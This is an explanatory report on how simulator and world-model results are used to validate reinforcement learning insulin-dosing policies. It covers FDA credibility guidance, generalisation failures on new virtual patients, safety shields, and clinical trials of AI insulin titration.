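On January 18, 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of certain insulin treatments, including automatic controllers. According to a presentation by Cobelli (2022), one of the developers, the first approvals of human trials based on simulation alone followed in April and May. The University of Virginia said this cut development time from several years to six months. The FDA still required human trials, so simulated runs had to show only that a controller was safe enough to try on a small number of patients.

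Those human trials were necessary. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that hypoglycemia was much more frequent in patients using automatic controllers than in the virtual patients. The original simulator had underestimated the most dangerous outcome, much as Shmueli and Shperberg's world models underestimated cost. The developers revised the simulator and compared the new version with a clinical trial.

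### How much evidence a model needs

The FDA has since published general advice on when to trust a simulation. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) builds on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In outline, a manufacturer should:

1. State a precise question about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but whether an implant will resist fracture under the worst expected load is acceptable.
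2. State the context of use, meaning what the model represents, how its results will help answer the question, and what other evidence there is.
3. Assess the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision.
4. Choose the evidence for the model's credibility, with more rigor where the risk is higher. For example, a laboratory comparison might use one sample, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion.
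5. Explain in advance why this evidence would be sufficient, preferably with feedback from the FDA, then collect it and judge whether it is.

In this guidance, verification means checking that the software solves the model's equations correctly and estimating the numerical error, which is a narrower meaning than in most work on policies. Validation has its usual meaning of comparing the model with the real world. FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained in a 2024 agency webinar on the guidance that V&V 40 implicitly assumes the evidence comes from controlled laboratory tests. The guidance also accepts other kinds of evidence, including comparisons with animals, individual patients or whole populations. It doesn't specify how much credibility each type of submission needs.

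The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models, so it does not cover a learned world model. In January 2025, the FDA proposed a similar approach for AI models in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, but that draft concerns drugs and biological products, not devices.

The same reasoning applies to a policy that engineers have verified only with world-model rollouts. Suppose the policy doses insulin, and the question is either whether patients can use it at home or whether a supervised trial can begin.

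| | Rollouts replace a clinical trial | Rollouts help select a policy for a supervised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will patients at home spend less than 4% of the time with low glucose? | Is the policy safe enough for three days under observation? |
| Model influence | High, because there is no other evidence | Lower, if separate dose limits and trained staff also protect patients |
| Consequence of an error | Severe hypoglycemia, possibly while the patient is asleep | Hypoglycemia that staff can usually treat quickly |
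| Validation needed | Comparison with many new patients using this policy, including periods of low glucose | A smaller comparison with earlier patients, including periods of low glucose |

Replacing a clinical trial would require so much data on patients using the policy that engineers would have to run something close to the trial anyway. The second use resembles what the FDA accepted in 2008. Extra rollouts would not count as validation in either case, because they add no real observations.

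### Reinforcement learning for insulin dosing

Most reinforcement learning algorithms for insulin dosing are trained and tested in the Virginia and Padova simulator, according to *GUIDE* (2026). Hypoglycemia is easy to express as a cost limit. A glucose sensor typically gives a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day. If each reading below 70 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) has a cost of 1, the usual clinical target of less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL corresponds to an average limit of about 11.5 per day. A policy could meet this limit with no low readings for three days and then almost four hours of low glucose on the fourth night.

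Even the average time spent with low blood glucose is often too high. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) presents a controller that kept virtual patients between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83.75% of the time. They were below 70 for 8.83% of the time, or about 127 minutes a day. The paper describes this as a 60% reduction compared with standard controllers, but it is more than twice the clinical target. *Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Asian Patients* reports that real patients using an existing automated system spent 79.9% of the time in range and 1.7% below it after 12 weeks. The two groups are not directly comparable, but the second result shows that the target is achievable.

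In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) examined whether policies remain safe for new patients. They built a simulator from the same family of equations and trained eight constrained algorithms, each on a single virtual patient per age group and type of diabetes. They then tested the policies on nine other virtual patients. Their example safety targets were glucose in range more than 80% of the time and a risk index below 5. The index treats low glucose as more dangerous than high glucose, so a reading of 50 mg/dL counts about as much as one of 250 mg/dL.

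| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on their training patients, and none met either target on new ones. Training on one patient makes this a severe test, and some of the drop may be due to test episodes lasting seven days instead of one. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses 18 virtual patients for training instead of one, with six more for validation and six for testing. But the virtual patients in each study share the same basic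 equations, so they probably differ less from each other than from a real patient.

Kwon and colleagues also added a shield that uses a learned model to predict glucose over the next two hours for each of the policy's most likely doses. It penalizes doses for which predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical threshold of 70. Under their theorem, if the model overestimates glucose by at most 10 mg/dL throughout those two hours with probability 1 − α, a permitted dose keeps the patient's glucose at 70 mg/dL or above with at least that probability.

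The model's average error was only 2.8 mg/dL, but an average doesn't show how often the error exceeds 10 mg/dL. The guarantee can also weaken if α is an average over many situations, because the shield is more likely to permit a dangerous dose when the model overestimates glucose. Suppose the model overestimates by more than 10 mg/dL in 2% of cases and the shield permits one dose in five. If all these overestimates are among the permitted doses, up to 10% of permitted doses could cause hypoglycemia.

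The implemented shield differs from the one in the theorem. It makes risky doses less likely instead of forbidding them, and it suspends its predictions while glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL to avoid overreacting to noise.

The shield still helped in simulation. For type 2 diabetes with a pump, it raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 14 percentage points, to 93%. For type 1 diabetes, the largest gain was 8 points, and two algorithms did slightly worse with the shield. The shield's model was trained on data from the same simulator. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make its predictions wrong.

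### From a learned patient model to real patients

The closest medical example of a policy trained in a world model predates these studies. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a model on the records of 12,981 hospital patients to predict how glucose would respond to treatment. They then trained a dosing policy through interaction with this model, using a second training objective to keep its doses close to those of physicians. This objective should also keep the policy nearer to situations the records cover.

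The patient model was not accurate enough to verify the policy by itself. On patients from other hospitals, its predictions were off by an average of 2.28 millimoles per liter (mmol/L), or about 41 mg/dL. If it predicted 5.5 mmol/L, well within the target range of 3.9 to 10, an error of that size could mean the true value was 3.2, which is too low.

Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore ran several more checks before treating patients. In a test with 15 physicians, the policy's doses differed from experts' doses by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior ones. Off-policy evaluation on past records also favored the policy. In the final trial, which had no control group, the mean glucose of 16 patients fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe hypoglycemia. With so few patients, the absence of cases rules out only severe hypoglycemia rates above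 17%, at 95% confidence.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of a related system, which the paper does not describe as reinforcement learning. The trial randomly assigned 149 hospital patients to insulin doses recommended by AI or chosen by senior physicians. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with AI and 73.6% with the physicians, which met the trial's standard for showing that the AI was no worse. No one in either group had severe hypoglycemia. But physicians reviewed every AI recommendation and rejected eight of 760, so the trial tested the system with human review. If those eight included dangerous doses, the system alone would have done worse.

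Reinforcement learning for automated insulin delivery has also reached a clinical trial. The UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA clinical trial explores AI-powered insulin delivery for better diabetes care* (2025) announced FDA approval to test a feature that adds learned insulin doses to an existing automated system. Computer simulation again helped secure the approval. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 16 adults and a planned completion date of July 2025. According to TrialX, participants use the existing system at home for a week, then spend three days at a hotel before using the new feature at home. A 2026 review, *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, still describes reinforcement learning for mealtime insulin as an emerging research tool, not an established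 part of routine care.

### Changes after approval

An approved policy may later need retraining, for example because a new glucose sensor has different errors. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for such changes together with the device. Under guidance the FDA finalized in December 2024, the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device describes each planned change, how it will develop and test the change, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Separate draft guidance from January 2025 covers AI-enabled devices more broadly, including what manufacturers should submit about their data and testing and how they should monitor devices in use.

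These plans make the choice of test especially important. Suppose a manufacturer plans to retrain its insulin policy every year and release the new version if patients spend less than 4% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL. Old recordings can't directly show what different doses would have done, so the manufacturer may want to test the policy with rollouts in a world model. If it retrains that model on the same new data as the policy, the two can share errors, and the FDA will have approved the test without seeing the world model used to test each new version.
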